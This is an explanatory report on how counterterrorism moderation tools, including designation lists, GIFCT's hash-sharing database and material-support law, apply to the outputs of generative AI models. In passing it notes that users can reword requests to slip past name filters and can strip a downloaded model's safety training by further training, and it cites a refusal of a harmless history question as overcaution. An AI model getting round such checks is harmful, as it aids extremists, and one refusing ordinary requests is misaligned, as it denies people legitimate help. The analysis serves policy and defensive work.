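# Applying counterterrorism content moderation rules to the outputs of generative AI models

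## How platforms classify terrorist content, and what changes when a model writes it

Content moderation means deciding what an online service will carry and removing or limiting the rest. One branch covers terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC), which is material that a platform or a law restricts because it comes from, supports or incites terrorism or violent extremism. Since 2016, the large platforms have built shared tools for moderating TVEC, including databases for recognising copies of known files and procedures for the hours after an attack. They also keep lists of banned groups and have policies that allow users to discuss terrorism but not to promote it. They designed these tools and rules for posts and files that people upload. Generative AI models now produce text, images, audio and video on request, and the companies that offer them (providers) face similar decisions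 about material that did not exist until a user asked for it.

### Why there is no agreed definition

Moderators have too many definitions of terrorism to choose from. *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism*, a guide from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body that runs the main shared tools, compares 82 definitions: 60 national definitions of terrorism, 4 from intergovernmental bodies, and 18 national definitions of violent extremism. Countries disagree even on the core elements of a definition.

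The United Nations has not agreed on a definition of terrorism, although the subject has been on the General Assembly's agenda for decades. At its eightieth session, the Assembly recommended that a working group meet at the next session to try to finish a draft comprehensive convention, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. Much of the disagreement is over who counts as a terrorist. According to a UN summary of a 2024 debate, one delegate asked other states to put Jewish settlement movements on global terrorist lists and called for a legal definition of terrorism. States would have to settle cases like this one in any agreed text.

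In *Defining Terrorism*, the legal scholar Alan Greene argues that a single definition will always be broad because it has to accommodate the lowest common denominator. He proposes several definitions, each fitted to its purpose. GIFCT takes a similar approach in practice. It keeps the question open in its research and events, but GIFCT (2023) explains that the shared database needs narrower terms because companies may act on what they find there.

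Individual companies have more freedom, and their approaches differ. To join GIFCT, a company must have a policy that explicitly prohibits terrorist or violent extremist activity, but GIFCT does not advise members on which groups to ban. According to VOX-Pol's *The Interoperability of Definitions of Terrorism and Violent Extremism*, Meta is the only one of GIFCT's four founding companies with a definition of terrorism; the others rely on definitions of violent extremism and on designation lists, which are official or company lists of organisations and people to treat as terrorist or dangerous.

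### GIFCT and the bodies around it

GIFCT began as a response to the jihadist group ISIS, which recruited openly on social media in the mid-2010s. *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025), an insider account by two GIFCT employees, describes company representatives comparing notes in the corridors of government meetings. The companies had noticed that a recruiter might make contact on a large open platform and then quickly move the target to a smaller, less regulated one, so no single company saw the whole approach. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched the infrastructure for a shared database of hashes, short numerical fingerprints that let a company recognise a copy of a file without being sent the file itself. They founded GIFCT the following June.

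On 15 March 2019, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the murders on Facebook. Facebook reported removing about 1.5 million uploads of the video in the first 24 hours. The attacker did not belong to any group on the list that then determined what the database covered, and GIFCT's founders had no agreed procedure for responding to such an attack. GIFCT then wrote one, and in 2020 it became an independent non-profit.

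By November 2026, GIFCT had 44 member companies, and Meta chaired its operating board (GIFCT, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined in 2025 along with SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype, a record intake according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop generative models, were already members. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not appear in its alphabetical place among the logos on GIFCT's *Membership* page, last updated in September 2026.

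Tech Against Terrorism is a UN-mandated group that has worked with GIFCT since 2017, largely by running workshops for smaller platforms. The Christchurch Call is a set of commitments to eliminate TVEC online, which the governments of New Zealand and France launched with technology companies two months after the mosque attacks. GIFCT's four founders signed up at the start, which brought in Microsoft, Meta and, through YouTube, Google. OpenAI and Anthropic followed in November 2023, as Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) reported from the Call's summit in Paris. Although both support the Call, Google and Meta stayed away from that summit, and President Macron criticised them for it, according to Witton's *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (2023).

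### Three questions in place of a definition

Without a definition, platforms classify material by asking narrower questions about it. GIFCT calls the inclusion rules for its database a taxonomy and organises them around three questions: who produced the content, what terrorist or violent extremist behaviour it shows or relates to, and what form it takes (image, video, PDF or URL).

A producer criterion classifies content by who made it, and is the easiest of the three to apply consistently. If a video carries the logo of an ISIS media office, and ISIS is on the list, a moderator can act without weighing what the speaker meant. GIFCT and Tech Against Terrorism were recommending logos and slogans as identifying marks to small companies as early as 2018, according to GIFCT's timeline. The first version of the database, in 2017, used only this criterion, admitting images and videos only from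 people and groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. That list was attractive because companies with different policies could all accept it, but the Christchurch attack exposed its limits.

A behaviour criterion classifies content by what it does or shows, such as recruiting for a group or giving instructions for an attack, regardless of who made it. When GIFCT admitted the Christchurch material, it dropped the requirement that the person who made the content be on a list. But the new rule covered footage made by attackers or their accomplices, so a moderator still had to ask who had filmed it. Fink and Saltman's description of the change as a move from list-based to behavioural criteria is therefore only partly right. Later expansions added attackers' manifestos and behavioural labels for things like glorification and recruitment, but the taxonomy still starts from terrorist and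 violent extremist producers.

The form of terrorist content determines which moderation tools can work. A hash is useful for a video that thousands of people repost, but much less useful for a paragraph that anyone can reword, and chatbots mostly produce text. According to GIFCT's *How We Implement Our Mission and Our Incident Response Framework* (2023), its hash-sharing database held about 400,000 distinct items in November 2023. Roughly two thirds were images and one third video, with "few instances of texts".

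### Where a model provider can apply a rule

A platform normally sees a post only after its author has finished it. A model provider is involved earlier and can apply a rule during training, to the user's request, to the model's output or to the user's account.

In training, developers show a model examples of requests it should decline and of answers it should give instead. The model learns the rule as a tendency spread across its numerical parameters, rather than as a list of names to check. This tendency may hold for familiar wordings and fail for unusual ones. It is also slow to change, although providers can add written instructions at the start of every conversation and revise those quickly. Before launch, testers known as red teams try to make the model produce prohibited material so that developers can fix the failures the testers find.

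A provider can run a user's request through a classifier, a program (often itself a language model) that assigns content to a policy category, and block the request before the model answers. The provider can check the output in the same way, either while the model is writing or before the user sees the result. Using both checks helps because a historian's question full of extremist vocabulary may lead to a harmless summary, while a bland request to "continue the story" can lead to a call for murder, depending on what came before.

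At the account level, a provider can look across many conversations and can warn the user, ban them or inform the police. In early 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had not told the authorities when it banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company then found that the attacker had used a second account. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to regularly review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag potential violence. A milder option than a ban is to direct the user to support. The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reported that ThroughLine, a startup that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired to direct users at risk of self-harm to crisis support, was in talks with the Christchurch Call about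 doing something similar for violent extremism.

How well these measures work is poorly documented. A report by GIFCT's working group on AI (GIFCT, 2025) covers red-teaming, trained refusals, prompt filtering and the removal of outputs. The group's members came from companies, governments and civil society and did not speak for GIFCT. The report concludes that there is limited evidence on whether companies deploy such measures enough or apply them too widely. It finds that the quality of red-teaming "varies drastically" and that moderation has gaps in some languages and regions. It also warns that risks persist as long as some models, including open-source ones, lack safeguards. When a person downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, the provider cannot see the request, the output or the account. The model's safety training is the only safeguard left, and the person can often undo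 it with further training.

### An upload beside a generation

One user might post an ISIS recruitment video to a file-sharing site. Another might ask a chatbot to write an ISIS-style speech urging young men to join the fight.

The video has a producer, and copies have probably appeared on other platforms already. The speech is new, and was made by the requester and the model without the involvement of any member of ISIS. The requester might be a recruiter, but might equally be a novelist or a researcher who needs sample propaganda to test a classifier. All three could receive the same speech word for word. Any evidence of what they want it for is in the rest of the conversation, including their earlier requests, their explanations and what they asked for next.

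| | Upload | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | An author, and often a separate person who posts it | A requester and a model |
| Earlier copies | Often many | Usually none |
| Audience | The public, or a group | Often one reader |
| Evidence of intent | Caption, account history, place of posting | The request and the conversation around it |
| When the company can first act | Once the file or post exists | Before the content exists |
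| Usual responses | Remove, restrict, label | Refuse, answer in part, redirect |

Uploads and model outputs differ less sharply than a table suggests. Many uploads are also new. When a person types a fresh tirade into a forum, moderators have nothing to match it against. Models change how much of this material people can produce and how much skill they need to produce it. Model outputs, meanwhile, are not always new. If a user pastes an existing ISIS text into a chatbot and asks for a translation, the output comes from an earlier text with a known producer. The working group lists rapid translation among the ways extremists can use generative models.

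Users also upload what models generate. If the requester posts the speech on social media, the platform's rules apply to it as they would to any other post, but the platform can't see the conversation that might have explained it. The AI provider has that conversation, which is evidence of intent, but lacks the platform's evidence of audience.

### Content and activity

Much of what worries providers falls outside extremist content in the ordinary sense. The GIFCT working group separates terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC) from terrorist and violent extremist activity, meaning online actions that may not produce any content. It says a company has to analyse such activity through other signals, such as a user's interactions, payments, direct messages or behaviour in a game.

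The distinction between content and activity is even more useful for chatbots than it was for platforms. The working group cites attacks in New Orleans, Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala, Finland, in which the attackers reportedly used AI to plan or to work out ideas. A person planning an attack may ask for things that look nothing like propaganda, such as a summary of a public document, some arithmetic or a comparison of two products. A moderator who read any one of those answers without knowing who asked or seeing the earlier messages would find nothing to remove, because the relevant evidence is the sequence of requests, which is activity rather than content.

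Radicalisation can work in a similar way. The working group describes chatbots and AI companions that imitate extremists and build an emotional attachment with the user, and warns that memory features can reinforce harmful views over time. A conversation can push someone towards violence even if no single message breaks a rule. Tests of this are recent. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, for which researchers tested how 11 chatbots respond when a user brings them a grievance.

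Platforms are moving in the same direction for their own reasons. The first of the 2026 groups in GIFCT's *Year Six Working Groups* aims at "moving beyond hashing" to audio, URL sharing, and the paths users take between services. This requires platforms to collect new signals. An AI provider that stores conversations already has the most informative signal, the conversations themselves, but can use it only by reading, or having a program read, what users wrote believing no one else would read it. The working group acknowledges that the more privacy a provider gives its users, the less it can monitor.

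A rule about activity still does not settle how the model should respond to a single request from a user with no history. Providers have borrowed from platforms' content rules to decide this, so the example of the speech in the style of ISIS is relevant again. Platforms ask who produced the content, what it does or shows, and what form it takes. Which of these questions can a provider still answer about a model output well enough to act on?

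## Lists of designated organisations and people

The simplest way to decide which producers of content count as terrorists is to keep a list of names. A government or an international body designates groups and people, and a company adopts that list, often adding names of its own. When a reviewer or an automated system connects a post or an account to a listed name, the company applies the penalty in its policy, from removing the post to closing the account.

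Matching content to a name on a list is the hard step. GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists* notes that platforms struggle to identify a group's members unless a user declares membership or the account has obvious marks of it. Even then, a single post of terrorist material might come from an activist raising awareness, an academic or a news outlet.

### The main government lists

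The UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list is among the most widely accepted, but it is narrow. When technology companies limited their shared hash database to this list, nearly all the content in the database related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, ISIS or other groups the UN had designated, according to GIFCT (2021). The list did not cover Anders Breivik, who released a manifesto before killing 77 people in Norway in 2011.

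The United States keeps several lists. The best known is the State Department's list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025), the Secretary of State can add a group that is foreign, engages in terrorism or retains the capability and intent to do so, and threatens US nationals or the country's defence, foreign relations or economic interests. Anyone under US jurisdiction who knowingly gives a listed group "material support" commits a crime. A separate sanctions programme covers Specially Designated Global Terrorists (SDGTs), which can be individuals or groups.

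*The end of US-led global counter-terrorism* (Phillips, 2025) compares the US list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs) with the UK and EU lists. In September 2025 the FTO list had 81 groups, about half of them Islamist. The UK list had 84, about 70 percent of them Islamist, and unlike the US list, it included domestic organisations. The EU list had only 22, about a third of them Islamist. The FTO list has grown since then, and the National Counterterrorism Center's *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026) shows 96 groups.

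### Meta's two tiers

Meta has an unusually detailed public policy for turning such lists into rules, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, which sorts banned groups and people into two tiers. Tier 1 contains terrorist, hate and criminal organisations, including every group or person the US government has designated as an FTO, an SDGT or a major drug trafficker. Tier 2 contains armed groups that fight soldiers or states without deliberately targeting civilians, along with groups that prepare for or advocate violence but may not have carried any out.

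Meta bans the organisations and people in both tiers from its platforms and removes posts that glorify them. The tiers differ mainly in which kinds of support Meta removes. For Tier 2, it removes only material support, meaning money, goods or recruitment. For Tier 1, it also removes calls to action and posts that pass on a group's official communications without condemning, reporting or neutrally discussing them. Meta also defaults to removing references to Tier 1 names, such as ambiguous jokes, when it cannot tell what the user meant.

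Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated in October 2026, describes the company's own process for adding names as "agnostic to region or ideology". However, Meta can remove a group that has given up violence only if the US government does not designate it under any of the three programmes. The US government can therefore put a name in Tier 1 and keep it there, whatever Meta's analysts conclude. Outsiders cannot check the list because Meta keeps it secret, citing security and legal risks and the possibility that banned groups would use it to evade enforcement.

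### Lists built from other lists

Smaller platforms can use the work of Tech Against Terrorism, whose Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP) alerts companies to terrorist material on their services. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *Transparency Report* (2022), TCAP's inclusion policy is based on legal designation by democratic states and supranational institutions. In its first year, TCAP covered ISIS, al-Qaeda, their official affiliates, the Taliban, designated far-right groups and the Christchurch attacker. The organisation applies the same test to its moderator guides to symbols and terminology, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

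Tech Against Terrorism requires a democratic source for designations, which excludes the Russian and Chinese lists but not the biases of democratic governments. GIFCT (2022) accepts hashes of links that TCAP has flagged if they also meet GIFCT's own criteria. A national government's decision, including any bias in it, can therefore affect a company that never consulted that government's list.

### The politics of who gets listed

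The oldest complaint about lists is that they concentrate on Islamist groups. Many people interviewed for a human rights assessment of GIFCT saw the early database's narrow scope as part of a broader bias in counterterrorism. National lists also differ in how much of the far right they cover. By Phillips's count, Canada and the UK each listed eight far-right organisations in 2025, while the US FTO list had none. The July 2026 chart still shows no white supremacist group. American groups such as Atomwaffen are ineligible because they are not foreign, but Phillips points out that this does not explain the absence of European groups.

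Other countries used to follow the American list closely. Phillips found that a US listing was one of the best predictors of whether another state would list the same group, even for Russia and Pakistan. Other countries' lists diverged from the American one in 2025, when the State Department began listing Latin American drug cartels and gangs. Most definitions of terrorism require a political motive, but these groups mainly want money.

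In September 2025, Phillips wrote that few countries were following the United States. Verza (2026) reports in *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America* that Guatemala and Argentina have since taken similar steps against some groups. Verza describes the strategy as a pretext for the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro and for dozens of attacks on boats, which killed more than 200 people. Verza also reports that the United States had designated 22 criminal groups in the region by November.

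The cartel listings probably changed little for Meta, since Tier 1 covers large criminal organisations anyway, but the American listings of far-left groups may matter more. In November 2025 the State Department designated as SDGTs four European groups that it linked to antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement, and announced that it would also make them FTOs (Thomson Reuters, *U.S. designates four Antifa-linked groups as global terrorists and foreign terrorist organizations*, 2025). All four appear on the July 2026 chart. *Trump's antifa terrorism threat does not exist* (Blazakis, 2026) rejects the administration's account of the danger, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many security experts consider the administration's focus on the far left disproportionate.

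That report concerned three further listings in August 2026: the British protest group Palestine Action, the pro-Palestinian group Masar Badil, and Autistici/Inventati, an Italian non-profit that had hosted email and websites for activists since 2001. The Treasury's sanctions office said that Autistici/Inventati supplied hosting and encrypted tools to far-left groups including the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the US, UK and EU all list, according to JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026). Within a week the non-profit had lost its .org domain, payment processor and bank. Eleven days after the listing it announced that it would close, which would shut down about 16,000 mailboxes and 10,000 blogs, according to The Next Web's *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation*.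 EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, called the listing an attack on independent internet infrastructure.

By the wording of Meta's policy, all Specially Designated Global Terrorists (SDGTs) belong in Tier 1, so a designated web host is now in the same category as ISIS. Posting a Palestine Action statement without a caption would count as support. Patel (2026), in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, warns of a further step, in which the government falsely ties American citizens and groups to foreign terrorism in order to use counterterrorism tools on them. A company that imports the list automatically would not notice this, because it has no review step.

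### What a model provider can do with a list

A provider can use a list to screen customers, much as a bank does. The entry for Autistici/Inventati in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the Treasury's public lookup tool, gives a website, an email address and a street address, which a provider can compare with its own records. Screening works best for businesses that sign contracts and pay invoices. A free chatbot account may have only an email address attached, and most people who sympathise with a listed group are not on any list.

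Searching users' requests for listed names is easy, but a match is weak evidence that a request breaks the rules. Students write essays about Hamas, journalists check ISIS claims of responsibility, and people who fled a group describe it in asylum applications. Matching also flags requests that have nothing to do with a listed group. The Somali jihadist group Al-Shabaab takes its name from an ordinary Arabic word for young people, which is also the name of a football club in Riyadh. A provider might still use names as a quick first filter, sending matches to a more accurate classifier rather than refusing requests because of the name alone.

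Many models can now search the web, so a provider can also block a listed group's official media. The National Counterterrorism Center's chart names many of the outlets, including ISIS's Amaq News Agency and its al-Naba newsletter. It also includes Fars and Tasnim, two large Iranian news agencies, as media of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which the US has listed since 2019. If a provider blocked both, its model would lose two routine sources on Iranian politics. Other groups leave a provider little to block, as the chart shows no logo or media outlet for three of the four antifa groups.

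Finally, developers can use a list to choose which groups to cover when they train a model to refuse requests for propaganda. The model may then pick up the list's biases. A developer who drew examples in proportion to the FTO list would include plenty of jihadist material and no white supremacist material. Lists also change faster than models. The US removed Yemen's Houthi movement from the FTO list in February 2021, four weeks after adding it, and put it back in March 2025. It removed the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham in July 2025, after the group led the overthrow of the Assad government. A developer who wants a model to apply the current list would do better to keep the names in a separate table that software checks when a request comes in.

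None of these measures catches new text written in a listed group's style. No listed group produced the ISIS-style speech from the previous section, and a user can request it without using a name on the list, for example by asking for "a speech by a commander calling believers to defend the caliphate". The provider could check the output for slogans and phrases, but it would then be classifying the text by what it does, and would use the list only to help choose which phrases to look for.

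### One name in three requests

A name filter would flag any request that mentions al-Shabaab, which the US has listed since 2008, regardless of what the user wants. It would flag a user who asks why the group lost control of Mogadishu in 2011, one who pastes in a statement from the group's media arm and asks for an English translation, and one who asks for a notice urging young Somalis abroad to join.

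The history question is harmless, and the listing doesn't affect the answer. A model that refused would deny the student help without protecting anyone.

The recruitment notice is also easy, because a provider with a rule against recruiting for violence can refuse it without a list. If the user replaced al-Shabaab with an obscure militia or an invented name, the notice would still urge people to join an armed group. Because al-Shabaab is a real organisation seeking recruits, its name in the request might still justify looking at the account more closely.

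A list helps most with the translation, because the producer of the source text is on it. A user who offers no explanation may be preparing the text for distribution, but court interpreters, reporters and counterterrorism analysts also need such translations. On Meta's platforms, the surrounding post would often determine whether the text is removed, because Meta removes a Tier 1 group's official communications when they appear without a caption that reports on, discusses or condemns them. A chatbot user who asks for a translation has not yet published anything, so there is no caption. The provider could translate a claim of responsibility to help journalists but only summarise a recruitment appeal, which again means judging the text by its content.

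### Material support and *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*

The user's identity also matters under American law. The material support statute covers almost any property or service, including training and expert advice, with exceptions only for medicine and religious materials. Prosecutors must prove that the supporter knew of the group's designation or its terrorist activity, but not that the supporter wanted to further terrorism.

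In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered whether the ban on material support for listed groups could apply to speech. An American non-profit wanted to teach the PKK how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. Other plaintiffs wanted to help the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the government could ban this help even though it consisted of speech about peaceful methods. It reasoned that such help could free up resources for violence and lend the groups legitimacy. But it said the statute did not cover independent advocacy, so people may praise a listed group or argue its case as long as they do not act under its direction or in coordination with it. The PKK and the Tamil Tigers were still on the FTO list in July 2026.

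Applied to a chatbot, the ruling makes liability depend on whom the provider knowingly helps, whereas content moderation usually judges the text. A provider could commit a crime by helping an account it knows belongs to the PKK write a polite letter to the UN, even though any moderator would allow the letter itself. The statute does not apply when a student unconnected to the PKK asks for an essay defending its cause, though the essay might break the provider's own rules. The law therefore gives providers a strong reason to act on what they know about customers but little guidance on what a model may write for everyone else.

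It is less clear what a provider "knows" when only an automated classifier has read the conversation. The Court was considering human teachers who knew whom they were teaching. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case under a different anti-terrorism law, the Court held unanimously that platforms had not aided and abetted an ISIS attack merely by running services that ISIS members used along with everyone else. That decision is somewhat reassuring for a provider whose users are mostly anonymous, but less so for one that has flagged an account as belonging to a listed group and left it open.

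### What providers publish

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its products to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". It also prohibits material support for organisations or individuals associated with any of these. The phrase "material support" comes from the statute, which applies only to designated foreign organisations, but Anthropic's rule has no such limit. The policy names no list and does not explain how Anthropic decides that an organisation is associated with extremism, so a user cannot tell whether it covers Palestine Action.

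The usage policies in force in 2025 for OpenAI, Google and Meta's downloadable Llama models also banned terrorist uses in general terms, without naming a list. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services was more specific, prohibiting praise or support for terrorist organisations and help with recruitment, but it did not name the organisations either. In 2016, however, Microsoft had used the UN list to define terrorist content on its consumer services. Meta's *Community Standards* cover AI-generated content, so its secret list applies to a model's output once somebody posts it on Facebook or Instagram.

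These companies may still use unpublished lists when they train models or review accounts. Sanctions law already requires American providers to check customers against government lists. Whether they should also adopt a public list for deciding what a model will write is an open question.

### The case for and against adopting a list

The best argument for adopting a government list is that a provider without one must decide for itself which movements are extremist, and users cannot see or contest those decisions. A government list is public, and a group on the FTO list can petition for removal or go to court. The Secretary of State must also review each listing at least every five years. Lists can also give companies the confidence to act. GIFCT cites Canada's 2021 listing of the Proud Boys, which let companies act against a group whose activity might otherwise have seemed "awful but lawful".

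These advantages depend on the government that keeps the list. GIFCT describes China using designations against dissidents and Gulf states using them against opposition figures. In 2022 a Russian court banned Facebook and Instagram for "extremist activities". Democratic governments have better procedures, but a listing can still have far-reaching effects before any court rules on it, as in 2026, when Autistici/Inventati was closing within two weeks.

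GIFCT recommends that companies compare national lists with those of multinational bodies and prefer lists with transparent procedures. A provider could follow this advice by keeping two lists. The first would determine whom it serves, and an American company would have to follow American law here, including listings it considers political. The second would determine what its model will write, and could include only names that the UN or several independent governments have designated. ISIS would easily qualify for the second list. A group that only the United States lists would not, so the model would assess requests about it on their content. The second list would still tilt towards Islamist groups, because governments agree most about those.

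A provider that kept such a list would also have to decide whether to publish it. Tech Against Terrorism's *Inscribing Online Counterterrorism Policies In a Human Rights Framework* advises platforms to publish as much detail as possible, explain any tiers, and invite experts and local civil society groups to comment. Meta's concern about evasion applies less to a chatbot, because if the model treated listed groups differently, anyone could reconstruct much of the list by asking for the same paragraph about one organisation after another and noting the refusals.

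## Shared databases of known files

A moderator using a designation list has to connect each post to a name on it. Platforms can skip that step for material that somebody has already reviewed, because software can recognise the file. GIFCT's hash-sharing database is meant for this, and lets companies share fingerprints of files but no user data.

### From one platform to the next

Suppose moderators at a video service find an ISIS recruitment film. They check it against GIFCT's inclusion criteria, which it meets because ISIS is on the UN sanctions list. Software computes the film's hash, and the service adds the hash to the database with labels for details such as the group involved and the behaviour shown.

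A week later, somebody uploads the same film to a file-sharing site that also uses the database. The site hashes the upload automatically, finds the match and sends the film to a reviewer, who decides what to do under the site's own rules. Adding a hash does not remove anything from another company's service, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). If the upload turns out to be part of a news report, the site can leave it up.

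The reviewer can also record whether the labels are right and whether the film belongs in the database, and other members can see that feedback. The video service may later withdraw the hash, perhaps because the feedback was negative or because privacy law required it to delete its copy of the film.

Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement have access to the database. GIFCT names 23 services that had connected to it or were connecting. Anthropic is not among them, and neither is X (formerly Twitter), which left GIFCT in 2025.

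### Exact and perceptual hashes

The database holds both cryptographic and perceptual hashes. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, matches only exact copies, because any change to a file produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash stays similar when a file changes slightly. For perceptual hashing, members use PDQ for images and TMK for videos.

In *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, compares the two methods by precision (how many of the matches are correct) and recall (how many of the copies in circulation the method finds). Thorley rates cryptographic hashes as very precise but low in recall. They are also quick to compute and small to store. Perceptual hashes find more copies, but they are somewhat less precise and take more computing power.

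PDQ, which Meta released publicly in 2019, reduces an image to a small greyscale version and measures 256 coarse patterns of light and dark in it. It records a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others, producing a 256-bit hash. Software compares two images by counting the positions at which their hashes differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. For example, the eight-bit strings 10110010 and 10100011 differ in two positions.

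Meta's documentation recommends treating two images as a match if their 256-bit hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer. A lightly altered copy whose hash differs from the original's in 20 bits therefore matches. The hashes of unrelated images differ in about half their bits, or 128. SHA-256 hashes are also 256 bits long, but the hashes of two versions of a picture differ in about 128 bits no matter how similar the versions look.

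If PDQ's bits behaved like independent coin tosses, the standard deviation of the distance would be 8 bits. The threshold would then lie 12 standard deviations below the average, and two unrelated images would match about once in 10<sup>37</sup> comparisons. False matches are more frequent in practice because real images often share features, as when two photographs show different men in front of the same black flag. Even so, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, cites error rates as low as one in 50 billion for some hash-matching tools. A company can raise the threshold to catch more altered copies, but this also produces more false matches.

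### What members may add

A low error rate is only useful if the right files are in the database. Files still qualify if their producer is on the UN list, which was the original criterion, or if they are attackers' own footage, which was added in 2019. After GIFCT (2021) collected proposals from outside experts, it also began to include attackers' manifestos and hashes of URLs that lead to terrorist material.

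Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), content from an unlisted producer that is not attack footage has to pass four tests:

- The producer is not a government body.
- The content carries a mark of affiliation, such as a logo, slogan or code.
- The group or movement behind it promotes hatred of people for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion.
- The content itself calls for violence.

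It must also be an attacker's manifesto, a branded terrorist publication, or a URL that Tech Against Terrorism has flagged. Branded publications probably still qualify, although GIFCT leaves them out of the list of additions on its current database page. The 2025 report includes "branded propaganda materials such as PDFs" in the scope and links to the 2022 criteria.

An ISIS-style speech that a chatbot writes for an unknown user would probably not qualify for the database, because no group published it and it is neither a manifesto nor a branded publication. If an ISIS media office released the same speech as a PDF under its logo, members could add it. The criteria do not cover how a file was made, so AI-generated propaganda is eligible on the same terms as other propaganda once extremist producers have released it as their own.

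### How large and how accurate the database is

The database has barely grown in recent years, according to approximate figures in GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024) and the two reports that followed it.

| End of year | Distinct items | Images | Videos | Texts | Total hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 390,000 | 290,000 | 96,000 | 200 | 2.3 million |
| 2024 | 408,000 | 330,000 | 78,000 | 200 | 2.3 million |
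| 2025 | 408,000 | 329,000 | 79,000 | 200 | 2.4 million |

GIFCT (2025) says the 2024 total was 38,000 higher than the year before, but its own figure for 2023 implies an increase of 18,000. The larger increase fits a baseline of 370,000 items, the total Thorley reported in March 2023, so GIFCT may have used an old baseline.

There are about six hashes for each distinct item, presumably because members hash the same item with several algorithms and hash altered copies. For a chatbot provider, the most important figure is the number of texts, which is still 200, as it was in Thorley's count. Of the hashes with a behavioural label, 76 percent concern the glorification of terrorist acts and only 6 percent concern recruitment or instruction, the kinds of material people fear a chatbot might write.

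Tech Against Terrorism keeps its own, smaller hash list, which draws on an archive of 53,990 files and covers 213,512 pieces of content. The organisation says terrorist hash databases are small compared with those for child sexual abuse material because terrorist groups release material irregularly and its status often depends on context, whereas work against child abuse material has had decades of legal backing and investment. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had 3,224,085 hashes of child sexual abuse material at the end of 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*. It added 317,101 newly identified images and videos that year, while the number of distinct items in GIFCT's database stayed flat.

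Outsiders cannot easily check whether GIFCT's entries are correct, because they have no access to the database and a hash does not show what the file contained. GIFCT says on its web page that nobody can recreate a file from its hash. Thorley was more cautious and mentioned signs that AI systems could partly reverse some hashing algorithms.

In 2024, GIFCT asked researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, to review the database. They led a working group that included member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. Their report examined the state of the database, how members use it, and how well the database and its criteria work. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, START recommended changes to improve accuracy and transparency, which GIFCT was to implement during 2025.

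One concern was how little members check each other's work. GIFCT reported that it was looking into barriers to giving feedback, in line with the group's findings. Only about 2 percent of hashes had feedback at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2023, members disputed the labels on 5 percent of the hashes they gave feedback on and almost never disputed whether the file belonged in the database. That is encouraging, but members choose which hashes to comment on, so it is weak evidence about the other 98 percent.

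### What a model provider can match

Hash-matching is easiest to apply to AI when users give a model files. Many chatbots accept images and documents, and a provider can hash these just as a platform hashes uploads. If a user uploaded a still from a known ISIS film and asked for a rousing caption, a match would identify the source even if the still showed only a man talking.

eSafety required Google and five other companies to explain how they dealt with terrorist material between April 2023 and February 2024. eSafety's *Summary of industry responses to mandatory transparency notices* (2025) found that Google compared images uploaded to its Gemini chatbot with hashes of known child abuse material, but not of known terrorist material. Google was already using GIFCT's hashes on YouTube and its file storage service, Drive, according to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025).

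Google had other safeguards for terrorist material. It ran uploaded images through a classifier trained to find policy violations, including terrorist content, and checked Gemini's responses with more classifiers before users saw them. In a Reuters story, Kaye described Google as using hash-matching on child abuse material made with Gemini, but eSafety's finding concerns images that users upload. The distinction matters because a hash of known material would not match a newly generated picture.

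At Google's request, eSafety later published an *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025). In it, eSafety clarified that 258 user reports about Gemini, which it had linked to AI-generated terrorist material, covered a broader category of dangerous content. eSafety also narrowed its finding that Google matched only exact copies, which now applies only to YouTube. It did not change its finding about uploads to Gemini. Google may have changed its practice since the reporting period ended in February 2024.

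There is a reasonable case for treating terrorist material differently from child abuse images. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, so a match is close to conclusive. A match with an ISIS film might come from a reporter trying to verify footage, and Australian law has defences for news reporting and research involving violent material of this kind. Providers can still check for matches with terrorist material but respond to them differently. A provider could let the model describe or date a matched image but not write a caption promoting it, and could take no action against the account unless other evidence pointed to a problem.

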